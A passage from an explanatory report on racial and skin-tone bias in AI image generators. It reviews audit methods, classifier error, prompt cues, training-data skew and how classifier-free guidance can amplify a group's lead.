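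The error rates come from other pictures, and the non-White faces in Balestri's set might be unusually ambiguous. Light-skinned people whom a viewer would call Latino or Middle Eastern are the most likely to have been labelled White, which is the main weakness of the 96% figure. DeepFace is much less likely to have mislabelled hundreds of Black or East Asian people as White, because software and human raters recognise those groups well.

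The counts for the small categories are less reliable. If DeepFace mislabelled 2% of White faces, it would have put about 30 of each generator's pictures in the wrong category. It labelled only 65 of Gemini's people and 50 of GPT's as anything other than White, so mislabelled White faces could account for roughly half of the first number and more than half of the second. The audit can't establish whether Gemini really drew 23 people who look Middle Eastern.

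DeepFace also has an Indian label, but Balestri's five categories already account for every picture. Either DeepFace labeled no faces Indian, or Balestri counted those faces among GPT's six Asian ones.

Exact shares are less reliable when the set of portraits is more racially mixed. FairFace labelled 49% of the people in Wei and colleagues' neutral portraits White. If it recognised only 83% of White faces, as it did on Onoda and colleagues' real photographs, and wrongly labelled 5% of the others White, the true share would be about 56%. White people would still be over-represented relative to the world's population.

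An auditor who knew how often each group is mistaken for each other group could correct all the shares at once. The correction fails when software confuses two groups almost as often as it tells them apart, because the denominator *s − f* is then close to zero. If *s* is 55% and *f* is 45%, the denominator is 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the count becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. Merging two such groups loses information but avoids reporting unreliable separate shares for them.

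### Measuring skin tone instead of race

Researchers can avoid assigning a race to a face by using skin tone instead, since a program can measure colour directly. They then usually match the colour to a scale. The Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight. It has six types, from I (palest) to VI (darkest), and distinguishes light tones more finely than dark ones. The sociologist Ellis Monk published a scale of ten tones in 2023 to cover the full range better.

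The measurement uses CIELAB, which describes a colour with three numbers: *L\** for lightness, from 0 to 100, *a\** for the position between green and red, and *b\** for the position between blue and yellow. Equal distances in CIELAB correspond roughly to equally visible differences, which is not true of distances between the red, green and blue values in an ordinary image file.

Balestri first corrected each picture for lighting. He evened out the contrast in lightness, then used the brightest part of the background to estimate the colour of the light. He left the face out of that estimate so that the correction would not remove the skin's own warm tones. Software then located the facial features and excluded the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. It sorted the remaining pixels into four clusters of similar colour and averaged the largest ones, which reduces the effect of glare and deep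 shadow. Finally, it matched that average to the nearest tone on each scale.

The two generators, which had looked almost identical by race label, came out quite differently.

| Prompt (each with "photorealistic") | Mean Monk tone, GPT | Mean Monk tone, Gemini | Fitzpatrick III or darker, GPT | Fitzpatrick III or darker, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 3.50 | 4.16 | 11% | 31% |
| a person | 3.52 | 5.14 | 6% | 71% |
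| an individual | 3.85 | 4.46 | 10% | 49% |
| someone | 3.42 | 4.49 | 7% | 31% |

Across the four prompts, about 45% of Gemini's faces were type III or darker on the Fitzpatrick skin-type scale, compared with about 8% of GPT's. Only 4% of Gemini's people had a label other than White, so at least 41% of its pictures showed someone with type III or darker skin whom the software called White. Types V and VI were rare in Gemini's pictures and never appeared in GPT's.

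The difference may arise because Gemini draws White people with more tanned or olive skin, or because DeepFace labelled some people White whom viewers would call Latino or Middle Eastern, the weak boundary described earlier. Lighting and styling may also explain part of it. Balestri notes that lighting, camera and background can shift a measured tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, and the average gap between the two generators is almost exactly one step. His correction reduces this problem but can't remove it.

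He also suggests make-up as a possible cause. Looking through the pictures, he found that the women often had blush or warm-toned cosmetics on skin that the program measured, while the men more often appeared in flatter, cooler light. Gemini drew mostly women and GPT mostly men, so this could widen the gap between them. But GPT's results don't fit this explanation well. The share of women in its pictures rose from under 1% for "a human being" to 72.5% for "someone", yet its average Monk tone became slightly lighter. Gemini drew about 99% women for both "a person" and "someone", yet the tones for those two prompts differed by more than half a step.

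The Virginia team also measured skin colour in CIELAB and warned that lighting, shadows and display can distort the result. It preferred continuous values to the Monk scale because it found neighbouring Monk tones hard to tell apart when sampling colours from images.

Skin tone is best used alongside race labels because it can't always replace them. East Asian and White people can have the same skin tone, so an audit that measured only colour might barely distinguish Hunyuan, the Chinese model that drew Asian people about 90% of the time, from a model that drew White people. But race labels alone would have hidden the difference between GPT and Gemini.

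### The objection to racial categories

Critics argue that this kind of measurement treats race as a fixed, objective trait, when racial categories differ between countries and have changed over time. The Virginia team concedes that "Hispanic" describes a linguistic origin and that Hispanic people can have any appearance, yet its classifier had to identify them by appearance. Nuria Oliver co-wrote both Wei and colleagues' audit and a 2025 paper, "The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise".

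Onoda and colleagues used written phrases to define a CLIP classifier's racial categories. They defined White with eight phrases, including "a photo of a light-skinned European person", and Black with phrases including "a portrait of a dark-skinned Black person". A light-skinned Black person fits the definition of Black less well. The researchers then used the classifier's scores to retrain generators, rewarding a batch of pictures for containing a convincing example of each category, so the generators learned to draw each group as the classifier defined it. They state that they optimise coverage of predefined categories, not fairness in a wider sense.

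Auditors usually reply that their labels describe appearance only. Wei and colleagues, for example, call their four categories a measurement device. This defence is reasonable, because people who see generated portraits do sort faces into races by appearance, and an audit cannot find that Black people are missing without some way to recognise who would count as Black. It is less convincing for categories with unstable boundaries, such as Hispanic or Middle Eastern, where the label may reflect the classifier more than what viewers see.

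In 2023, Luccioni and colleagues used a clustering method that doesn't need race labels and handles faces between two groups without special difficulty. However, they did use racial and ethnic terms in the prompts for the pictures that defined the clusters.

Saying that labels refer only to appearance also doesn't solve the problem of groups missing from the list. The Virginia team placed Native American and Pacific Islander people under Other because general-purpose classifiers recognise them less reliably. Onoda and colleagues have no category for Indigenous or multiracial people. If a generator left out any of these groups entirely, an audit with such a list would not show it.

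## The model's default and the prompt's effect: an audit by job, place and surname

Balestri used four near-synonyms, which is a narrow test of his claim that the White majority reflects "model-level priors". A better test would measure a generator's default separately from a word's effect on it, and would use prompts that differ more than "a person" and "someone" do.

### Separating the default from the cue

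Suppose an auditor gives a generator *K* neutral prompts, and let $p_k(i)$ be the share of people drawn for prompt *k* who belong to group *i*. The model-level prior is the average of these shares:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(i)$$

A prompt-linked cue is a word or phrase that doesn't name a race but moves the mix away from this average. The effect of a cue *c* on group *i* is

$$\delta_c(i) = p_c(i) - \pi(i)$$

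If a generator draws White people 80% of the time for neutral prompts and 60% of the time for "a farmer", the effect of "farmer" on the White share is −20 percentage points. The total variation distance (TVD) between the two racial mixes measures the shift across all groups. Both measures compare the generator with itself, so neither requires census data. A cue can have a large effect and still leave the mix far from the real population, or have no effect on a mix that already matches it.

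An average can hide variation between prompts, and entropy is a way to measure that variation. The entropy of a mix is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and its unit is the bit. It expresses how hard it is to guess the group of the next person. If every picture shows the same group, the entropy is 0. Two equally common groups give 1 bit, like a fair coin, and four give 2 bits. A mix of 90% and 10% has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because someone who always guessed the larger group would be right nine times out of ten.

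To find the variation between prompts, the auditor takes the entropy of the pooled mix, $\bar p$, and subtracts the average entropy within each prompt:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

This quantity is the mutual information between prompt and group. It states how much easier the guess becomes for someone who knows which prompt produced the picture. Here are two invented generators that both draw group A 90% of the time overall:

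| | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Mix for each prompt | 90/10 for every prompt | 100/0 for half the prompts, 80/20 for the other half |
| Entropy of the pooled mix | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Average entropy within prompts | 0.47 bits | 0.36 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.11 bits |

The pooled figure is 90% for both generators, but half the prompts in the second never produce anyone from group B, while every prompt in the first sometimes does. An audit that reported only the pooled figure would not show this difference.

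The formula gives 0.31 bits for gender when applied to Balestri's figures for GPT Image 1.5, out of a pooled entropy of 0.87 bits. He doesn't report race by prompt, but his totals imply that the mutual information for race is at most 0.06 bits, which is what it would be if all 50 people with a label other than White had come from a single prompt. A mix that is 97% White has only 0.23 bits of entropy, so the four prompts can't differ much from one another. It is still an open question whether some other kind of prompt would produce a different mix.

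### The Virginia audit

The University of Virginia team's audit, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used 150 prompts that include a job, a place or a surname but never a race. The team took these three cues from American antidiscrimination law, where they can serve as indirect evidence. For example, a lender that refuses mortgages by neighbourhood may be discriminating by race even if its documents never mention race.

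The prompts followed three templates: "A person who works as a [occupation]", "A person from [geographic area]" and "A person with the last name [surname]". The team made 50 versions of each template by sampling the jobs, places and surnames with the highest representation of each racial group in US census data. The same instruction followed each prompt, specifying a photorealistic portrait in the style of an ID photo, with one person, a neutral expression and a clean background.

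The team ran every prompt 100 times on Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell, producing 15,000 pictures per model. A vision-language model labelled the pictures by race and was least reliable for Hispanic people. The team then compared the racial mix for each prompt with census figures for that job, place or surname. The table gives the average total variation distance (TVD) between the two.

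| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All 150 | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

With 100 pictures per prompt, even a generator that matched the American population perfectly would score about 0.07 by chance, so chance alone does not explain any of these distances. The gap of 0.002 between Flux and Imagen is too small to distinguish from chance. The averages also depend on the prompts, which the team chose for their strong links to particular groups. Ordinary users' prompts might give higher or lower averages.

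None of the 150 prompts was neutral, so the audit can't measure the model's default, the prior π, or separate it from the effect of each cue. The total variation distance (TVD) from the census reflects both. Comparisons between prompts are more informative. For surnames, the standard deviation of the TVD was 0.23 in Flux and 0.22 in Imagen, about twice as large as for places, so the models matched the census closely for some surnames and poorly for others.

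The team has also released its method as a public tool, the University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*. The tool generates the full set of 15,000 pictures with any model available through Replicate, a paid service for running AI models, and each run takes hours.

### Names and places that changed the mix, and ones that didn't

For the surnames Chen, Kim and Schmidt, all three models came within 0.1 of the census. Most Americans called Schmidt are White, so a model that drew mostly White people would match the census for Schmidt even if the name had no effect. Flux and Imagen drew too many White people overall, so their matches for Chen and Kim are better evidence that the name had an effect. Stable Diffusion drew too many Asian people, so its match for Schmidt is the better evidence. Together, these matches show that a surname can override every model's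 default.

A high proportion of Americans with the surname Charles are Black, but the models drew too few Black people for it, as they did for other surnames of this kind. The Virginia team observes that the models match the census best when a name is closely tied to a national origin. A likely reason is that captions containing "Chen" mostly accompany pictures of Asian people, while "Charles" is also a first name and accompanies pictures of people of many races. The audit doesn't test this explanation.

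The effect of a place depended on the model. Most residents of Baltimore are Black, but for "A person from Baltimore", Imagen drew far too many White people and too few Black people. The other two models did not produce such a large surplus of White people.

Imagen generated 172 people labelled Black in 15,000 pictures, or 1.1%, although the team had deliberately included the jobs, places and surnames with the most Black people. Matching the census on just five prompts with a 40% Black share, at 100 pictures each, would have produced 200. Imagen's share of Black people was below the census share for every prompt where the census share was above 5%, and the gaps were largest for places and surnames where it was above 40%.

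Imagen matched the census share of Black people most closely for prompts such as the surname Chen or the job of information systems manager, where that share is small. A generator that hardly ever drew a Black person would also be accurate in these cases. All three models came close to the census for "software developer" too, but few American software developers are Black or Hispanic, so a model that left out both groups by default would come close whether or not it had learned the profession's demographics.

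This audit is better evidence of a persistent default than Balestri's, at least for Black people. They remained scarce in Imagen's pictures across 150 prompts that differed widely in meaning, including many that should have ended the scarcity. The White majority was less persistent, since a surname like Kim was enough to remove it.

### A model that drew too few White people

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the largest distance from the US census for all three kinds of prompt, but it drew too few White people, as well as too few Black and Hispanic people and too many Asian people. The Virginia team points out that the model's mix looks more like the world's population, which has a much larger share of Asian people than the United States.

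The surplus of Asian people was large for "a CEO" and "an actor", but for "a nail technician" the model drew a smaller share of Asian people than in the census. Asian Americans hold an unusually large share of nail technician jobs, so that cue should have raised the Asian share more than it did.

Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion behaved differently on job prompts, so a model's family name is a poor guide to its racial default. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) counted 8,000 pictures from four of them and found that 56.7% of the people looked White in version 1.5, 57.1% in version 2.1, 60.7% in SDXL and 62.0% in version 3 Medium. Those figures are close to the non-Hispanic White share of the United States population, though only 0.7% of the people pictured looked Indian.

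Developers train "Turbo" models to make a picture in a few steps instead of dozens, and this training can change the default. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared sped-up models with slower reference models on 32 job prompts. The mix of perceived skin tones shifted by an adjusted total variation distance (TVD) of 0.111 for a model called Turbo and 0.038 for one called LCM. A shift of 0.016 for a third, Lightning, could have been chance. The Virginia team tested fast versions from all three developers to save money, so its results may not hold for the slower, more expensive versions.

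### Faces that look alike

A generator could draw the right number of Black people and still give them all nearly the same face. This is called homogenisation, where the members of one group look more alike than the members of others. The Virginia team measured it with two neural networks that each turn a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP's embedding reflects the whole picture, including its style and composition, while the second network's reflects only the face. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and is close to 1 when they are nearly the same. In one example, the faces in two Stable Diffusion portraits, one for "A person from Oakland" and one for "A person from Queens", had a similarity of 0.838.

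For each racial group, the team took the average similarity among its members and subtracted their average similarity to people outside the group. The team calls the difference the homogeneity gap. Some gap is expected because people whom viewers place in the same racial group share physical features, so the useful comparison is between the gaps of different groups.

In all three models, people labelled Black looked more alike than people in the other categories. The effect was strongest in Flux, where the gap for Black faces was 0.110, even though Flux otherwise produced the most varied faces. For Asian people, the gap was larger for the whole picture than for the face (0.106 against 0.083 in Imagen), which suggests that clothing, lighting or composition repeated more than facial features did. Imagen's pictures for the surnames Nguyen, Kim and Tran had some of the highest gaps, between 0.22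 and 0.24. The racial mix for Kim closely matched the census, but the people looked unusually alike.

Stable Diffusion had the widest range of skin tones of the three models, but its pictures and faces were the most similar overall. The Black people it depicted had far darker skin on average than those depicted by the other two. Contrary to the usual pattern, its White faces had a larger gap (0.107) than its Asian faces (0.065).

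There are two reasons to treat the gaps for Black people with some caution. First, Imagen's 172 pictures may come from a handful of prompts, and pictures from the same prompt tend to look alike whatever the person's race. The sample is even smaller for Imagen's darkest skin tones, where the average face similarity of 0.405, against 0.183 for the next band, is based on 40 pictures. Second, the network used to measure similarity may be worse at telling faces apart in some groups. Balestri cites tests by the US standards agency NIST in which face recognition systems wrongly matched different people far more often in some demographic groups than in others. A network with this fault would give such faces high similarity scores even if the generator had varied them properly.

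### Emotion words

Unlike the Virginia audit, the eight-model audit by Wei and colleagues included a neutral prompt, so the effect of each cue can be calculated. The researchers inserted one of six emotion words into "A photorealistic portrait of a [emotion] person, front-facing" and made 1,000 portraits per word with each model. The last column below shows the TVD between the racial mix for each word and the neutral mix, pooled across all eight models.

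| Prompt | White | Black | Asian | Others | Distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 49.0% | 8.0% | 26.3% | 16.7% | – |
| Happy | 42.7% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 20.1% | 0.15 |
| Sad | 72.7% | 2.7% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 0.24 |
| Angry | 63.1% | 13.1% | 2.5% | 21.4% | 0.24 |
| Disgusted | 81.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 15.1% | 0.32 |
| Fearful | 81.8% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 8.4% | 0.33 |
| Surprised | 83.9% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 0.35 |

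"Surprised" raised the White share by 35 percentage points, although a word about mood contains no information about race. "Happy" was the only one of the six mood words that lowered the White share, and it more than doubled the share of Black people. Wei and colleagues summarise the pattern as a shift towards White, male and older faces under negative emotions. That is a fair summary of the averages, but "angry" also raised the Black share, from 8% to 13%.

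Of the six words, "angry" had the largest average effect across race, gender and age, mostly because of its effect on gender and age. The share of men rose from 58% to 95%, and the share of people aged 40 to 59 rose from 8% to 54%.

The mutual information between prompt and race across these seven prompts is about 0.12 bits. The figure for a typical model must be at least that high, because pooling lets shifts in opposite directions cancel.

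Hunyuan had the strongest default to a race other than White in the audit. About 90% of the people it drew for the neutral prompt were Asian. Adding the adjective "angry" cut that share to 20% or less, even if Hunyuan drew all 197 of the Asian people that the eight models produced for that prompt.

### Income and emergencies

Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, tested whether mentioning family income changes the skin tone in generated portraits. They asked three commercial generators for a government ID-style photo of someone in each of 210 occupations, once "from a high income family" and once "from a low income family". They made each request with and without added constraints such as a neutral expression and no make-up. After removing failed pictures, they used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to rate the skin tone in the remaining 2,515 on the ten-point Monk scale.

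| Generator | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income | Change in average tone (Monk steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100% | 83.7% | 1.54 darker |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 97.9% | 59.7% | 1.61 darker |
| Grok 2 Image | 91.4% | 65.0% | 0.79 darker |

"Light" here means the five lightest tones. Every occupation appeared with both incomes, so differences between jobs can't explain the result. The effect is large compared with the ordinary variation between pictures. For GPT-5 Image mini, the two averages are 1.8 standard deviations apart. The extra constraints reduced the difference a little, but the reduction could be due to chance.

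Every prompt specified an income, so the experiment can't show whether "high income" made skin lighter than the model's default, "low income" made it darker, or both. The labelling may also have affected the results. GPT-5 mini saw the whole picture when it labelled skin tone, so worn clothes or dim light might have led it to choose a darker tone for the same skin. Maurya and colleagues checked its accuracy on photographs of real people but not on generated images.

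The Virginia audit looked for a similar pattern in Flux's job prompts, which did not mention pay. Among the people labelled Black, skin was somewhat lighter in jobs with higher median earnings, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Naming a family's income seems to be a much stronger cue than naming a well-paid job.

The event described in a prompt can also act as a cue for skin tone. In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted seven models for scenes showing a drowning, a fall on a subway platform, a fall in the street, a fire, a car accident and a flood. They compared the results with matched scenes in which nothing went wrong. When the prompt described no one's appearance, 4.8% of the people in danger had dark skin, 68.2% had medium skin and 27.0% had light skin. Among the nearest bystanders, 43.4% had light skin.

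The bias score is the average difference between each category's share and an equal share. Across gender, age and skin tone, it rose from 13.8 percentage points in ordinary scenes to 22.1 in emergencies. The increase was smallest for skin tone, from 15.3 to 20.6, equivalent to a TVD rising from 0.23 to 0.31. Most of the skin-tone skew in emergencies was therefore already present in ordinary scenes. Smoke, water and night lighting could account for part of the rise.

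### Does Balestri's inference hold?

Balestri saw almost the same racial mix for four phrases and concluded that the phrases didn't cause it. A test by Wei and colleagues shows why this reasoning is weak. They compared "sad" with "unhappy" and found almost no difference in race (the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1). The two words carried the same cue, so both produced a mix that was about 73% White, compared with 49% for the neutral prompt. An auditor who had only those two prompts could mistake the 73% for the model's default.

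"A person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being" could share a cue. All four are English, and Balestri added "photorealistic" to each. People mostly use that word for paintings and computer graphics that imitate photographs, and rarely in captions for ordinary snapshots. If the training images captioned with it show mostly White people, the word alone could raise the White share equally for all four prompts. The Virginia team and Wei and colleagues also used "photorealistic", so their audits can't rule this out.

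To test Balestri's inference, an auditor would combine each of the four phrases with several styles, such as "photorealistic", "a phone snapshot" and no style word, and repeat the whole set in other languages. A few hundred pictures per combination would be enough to calculate the mutual information between race and each element of the prompt. A White share that stayed near 96% throughout would support the inference much better than his own four prompts do. If the share dropped sharply without "photorealistic", that word caused part of the skew he measured.

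The products may instead have changed Balestri's prompts before the image models received them. If a hidden step turned "someone" into "a young woman with fair skin and freckles", the default would come from the language model that wrote those words, and the result would look just as stable across the four phrases.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such an influence in open models. Some recent generators use a language model to interpret the prompt, under a standing instruction (the system prompt) that the user doesn't see. The researchers gave 1,024 prompts to four such generators and to four without a language model. On average, the first group's results were more skewed across gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't identify the cause.

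Park and colleagues then removed the system prompt and left the rest of the model unchanged. Neutral job prompts became less strongly associated with gender inside the language model, and gendered words were much rarer when the researchers converted its internal output back into text. The pictures changed less. Their average similarity fell from 0.874 to 0.857 in SANA 1.5 and from 0.911 to 0.908 in Qwen-Image, so most of the uniformity remained. The analysis of the system prompt is mainly about gender and doesn't show how the racial mix changes.

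The same kind of experiment would show whether the racial skew comes from the image model or from the language step before it. An auditor would give one image model the same neutral prompts with the rewriting or system prompt switched on and then off, and count the racial categories each time. If 96% of the people were White in both conditions, the default would come from the image model. If the share fell when the rewriting stopped, the language step would account for the difference. The auditor could also give the rewritten prompts to a different image model that does no rewriting, and see whether the skew appeared there too.

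Outsiders can do all of this with open models. With a closed product such as Gemini or GPT Image, only the developer can switch the hidden step off. Outsiders can only collect the rewritten prompts, if the product returns them, and count how often they include a race that the user never mentioned.

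## Stable Diffusion and its training data: how one group comes to dominate

Outsiders can trace a skew in early versions of Stable Diffusion back towards its source because they can inspect the training images. These came from LAION, a non-profit that the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew et al., 2026) recounts how LAION took image links from an archive of public websites and paired each image with its alternative text, the description provided for people who can't see the image. Its LAION-5B collection has 5.86 billion pairs. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were trained on the 2.3 billion with English captions.

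A skew can come from the people in the training images, the wording of the captions, the program that encodes the prompt, the procedure that generates the picture, or later training. Much of the evidence about these stages concerns gender, and applying it to race is often conjecture.

### The people in the training pictures

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in an earlier LAION collection of 400 million image-text pairs. A detector found about 277 million people. The researchers dropped those who appeared too small to classify and used software to assign a perceived gender and race to the remaining 200 million.

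Three vision-language models labeled a sample of seven million pictures by race, and the race classifier was trained on the examples where all three agreed. It chooses among seven groups and "unclear". On 648 test pictures, its agreement with two human annotators (a kappa of 0.638) was nearly as high as the annotators' agreement with each other (0.654).

The classifier labelled about 28% of the people White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest group. Southeast Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern people each made up a small fraction. The classifier labelled more than half of the people "unclear" because it found no visible sign of race. Of the rest, at least 56% were labelled White and about 14% Black.

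The data therefore has a White majority before any model learns from it, though the exact size of that majority is less certain. Stability AI used a different collection from LAION-400M, although Girrbach and colleagues expect the two to be similar. They also trained their classifier on pictures found by searching captions for words associated with each group, such as country names. It may therefore rely partly on dress or setting and fail to recognise a South Asian person in an ordinary office.

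In the 2023 study, at least 70% of the people that the first version of Stable Diffusion generated for the prompt "a photo of a person" were White. A 56% majority would not by itself explain that figure. The two studies used different labels, but the gap is large enough to justify looking for other causes.

### How well the data predict the output

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether the data predict a model's gender bias. They took more than two thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women in the LAION pictures whose captions contained it. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generate 100 pictures for each word and calculated the share of women in those pictures.

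A straight line relating the two shares accounted for 64% of the variation between words in version 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4. For CLIP, it accounted for 57% to 71%, depending on the test pictures. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that a linear relationship accounts for 60 to 70% of gender bias.

The figure measures how well the data predict *differences between words*. A straight line can fit well at any slope, so the model's output could still be more lopsided than its data for nearly every word. The result is also a correlation, because the researchers didn't retrain a model on a different mix of people to see whether the output changed.

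The 60 to 70% figure doesn't apply to race. Girrbach and colleagues call their results for race inconclusive, because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not White. Their study doesn't show that racial skew passes from data to output in a similar way, though that is reasonable to expect.

### Why the word "person" leans White

Linguists call a form "marked" if it carries an extra signal and "unmarked" if it serves as the default. English marks the plural with an "s" and leaves the singular unmarked. *Marked Personas* (2023) describes how scholars extended the idea to social groups. In American texts, writers usually leave out a White person's race but often mention the race of someone who isn't White.

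When captions name race less often for White people than for others, the absence of a racial term can become a sign that the person is White. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people in a training set look White, and that captions name the race of 5% of them and 50% of everyone else. The captions that don't mention race then describe 57 White people and 20 others. A model that learned what "a person" looks like from these captions would train on a group that is 74% White, although the whole set is 60% White.

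These percentages are invented, but LAION's captions show the same pattern for gender. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, but 10% of the engineers whose captions didn't mention gender. A prompt for "an engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention gender.

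The habit can also affect the program that encodes the prompt. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text half of CLIP, which learned to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. If the word "person" on its own mostly accompanies White faces in CLIP's training data, the numbers for "person" will be closer to those for White faces than to those for other faces.

In 2022, Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan found that CLIP tended to match White and male faces with the plain label "person", and other faces with labels that named a race or gender. Balestri summarises their work and a 2023 study by Ghosh and Caliskan, in which Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned men from Western countries.

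*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) measured the association by comparing CLIP's scores for "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person" on each White face. The description without race scored higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of the White faces in three collections. For Black and Asian faces, the description that named the race scored higher. CLIP therefore defaults to White more than to other groups, though not consistently.

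None of these tests measures how much the encoder changes the racial mix of the finished pictures. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the encoder's effect from that of the LAION data because CLIP's training data isn't public.

### How guidance can enlarge a lead

A diffusion model that simply followed its training would often produce pictures that fit the prompt loosely. Most systems therefore use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt *c* and once with an empty prompt, ∅. The program combines the two estimates as

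$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

where $x_t$ is the unfinished picture and *w* is the guidance strength. When *w* is 1, the result is just the estimate with the prompt. Higher values push the picture further towards whatever distinguishes this prompt from no prompt at all. The default in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5. Stronger guidance makes pictures match the prompt more closely, at the cost of variety.

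In an idealised reading, guidance draws pictures from the distribution

$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$$

Here *p(x)* is the probability of a picture under the empty prompt, and *p(c | x)* measures how well the prompt fits that picture. Because *p(c | x)* is raised to the power *w*, a small advantage in fit can become a large one.

Suppose that with an empty prompt, 60% of the people generated are from group A and 40% are from group B, and that a given prompt fits every picture of group A 1.2 times as well as every picture of group B. The ratio of A to B is then (60/40) × 1.2<sup>*w*</sup>.

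| Guidance strength | Share of group A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 7.5 | 85% |

The model and its training data are the same in every row, and only a setting changes.

Guidance favours the group that the prompt fits better, which may not be the larger group. If the prompt fitted group B 1.2 times as well, group A would fall to 28% at a strength of 7.5. The effect depends on how a group's share for the prompt compares with its share for an empty prompt. A model that drew 70% White people for an empty prompt and 64% for "a person" without guidance would, in the ideal case, draw only about 23% at the same strength. Markedness suggests that "person" fits White faces better, so guidance would increase their share, but this is an inference. Guidance could also enlarge the lead of Asian faces in a model such as Hunyuan.

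Real sampling only approximates these figures because the program exaggerates the prompt's effect separately at each noise level, and the combined steps don't reproduce the ideal distribution exactly. The toy case also assumes the prompt fits all pictures of a group equally well.

### What researchers have measured about guidance

In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (September 2026), Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues measured perceived gender, not race. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 three prompts, for a lawyer, a librarian and a scientist, and varied the guidance strength from 0 to 20. They used CLIP to score each picture from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine).

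Pictures of lawyers scored high and those of librarians scored low across the range of guidance strengths, while those of scientists stayed near the middle. The researchers also trained a small model to predict the scores without generating every picture. They used it to estimate the largest gap between the average score and 0.5 at any strength, which was 0.37 to 0.47 for lawyers, 0.41 to 0.51 for librarians and 0.07 to 0.17 for scientists. The lawyer and librarian results persisted across the range, which suggests that strong guidance isn't the only source of the skew.

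*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a smaller test of race. It divides a model's total bias into a part present at a reference guidance strength and a part that changes with guidance. In Stable Diffusion 3, with prompts for the faces of people in various occupations, the changing part of the racial bias spanned 20.2 percentage points. A modified form of guidance reduced this to 16.0 points, but lowered the average total bias only from 48.3 to 45.1. Guidance therefore affects racial bias in a real model, although these figures don't show which groups gained.

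Their gender experiment is better evidence of the mechanism. In Stable Diffusion 3, stronger guidance tended to lower the share of women depicted in a job unless that share was already above about 61%. The researchers attribute this to the empty prompt, which they infer produces more women than men, so guiding images away from it produces more men. When they altered the empty prompt to produce a smaller share of women, the threshold fell from 61% to 52%, as this explanation predicts. A similar experiment on race could test whether the empty prompt helps to produce a White majority.

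### Does the model amplify its data or reflect it?

Seshadri and colleagues asked whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance in its data. They compared the percentage of women in generated pictures of each job, *G*, with the percentage in training pictures, *T*:

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

A positive value means the generated pictures are further from an even split. The researchers tested 62 jobs with four prompts, generating 500 pictures for each combination. They left out jobs where the majority gender differed between training and output. The result for version 1.4 depended heavily on which training captions they used for the comparison.

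| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions meeting both conditions | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing short, neutral prompts with more specific training captions. A caption such as "young female mechanic" affects the training average but is weak evidence of what the model learned from "a mechanic" alone.

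The 0.68 figure understates amplification in ordinary use. More than half the captions in the original comparison stated a gender, and the model depicted the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions that didn't state one, the amplification was 2.05 points. Seshadri and colleagues present the experiment as a lower bound, since few users write prompts that match the training captions word for word.

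Later work suggests that a trained model's level of bias can vary with the settings used to generate images. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained small models on deliberately biased data, including face photographs in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. A model could produce less bias than its data contained when run with weak guidance and few steps, but the same model produced more with strong guidance.

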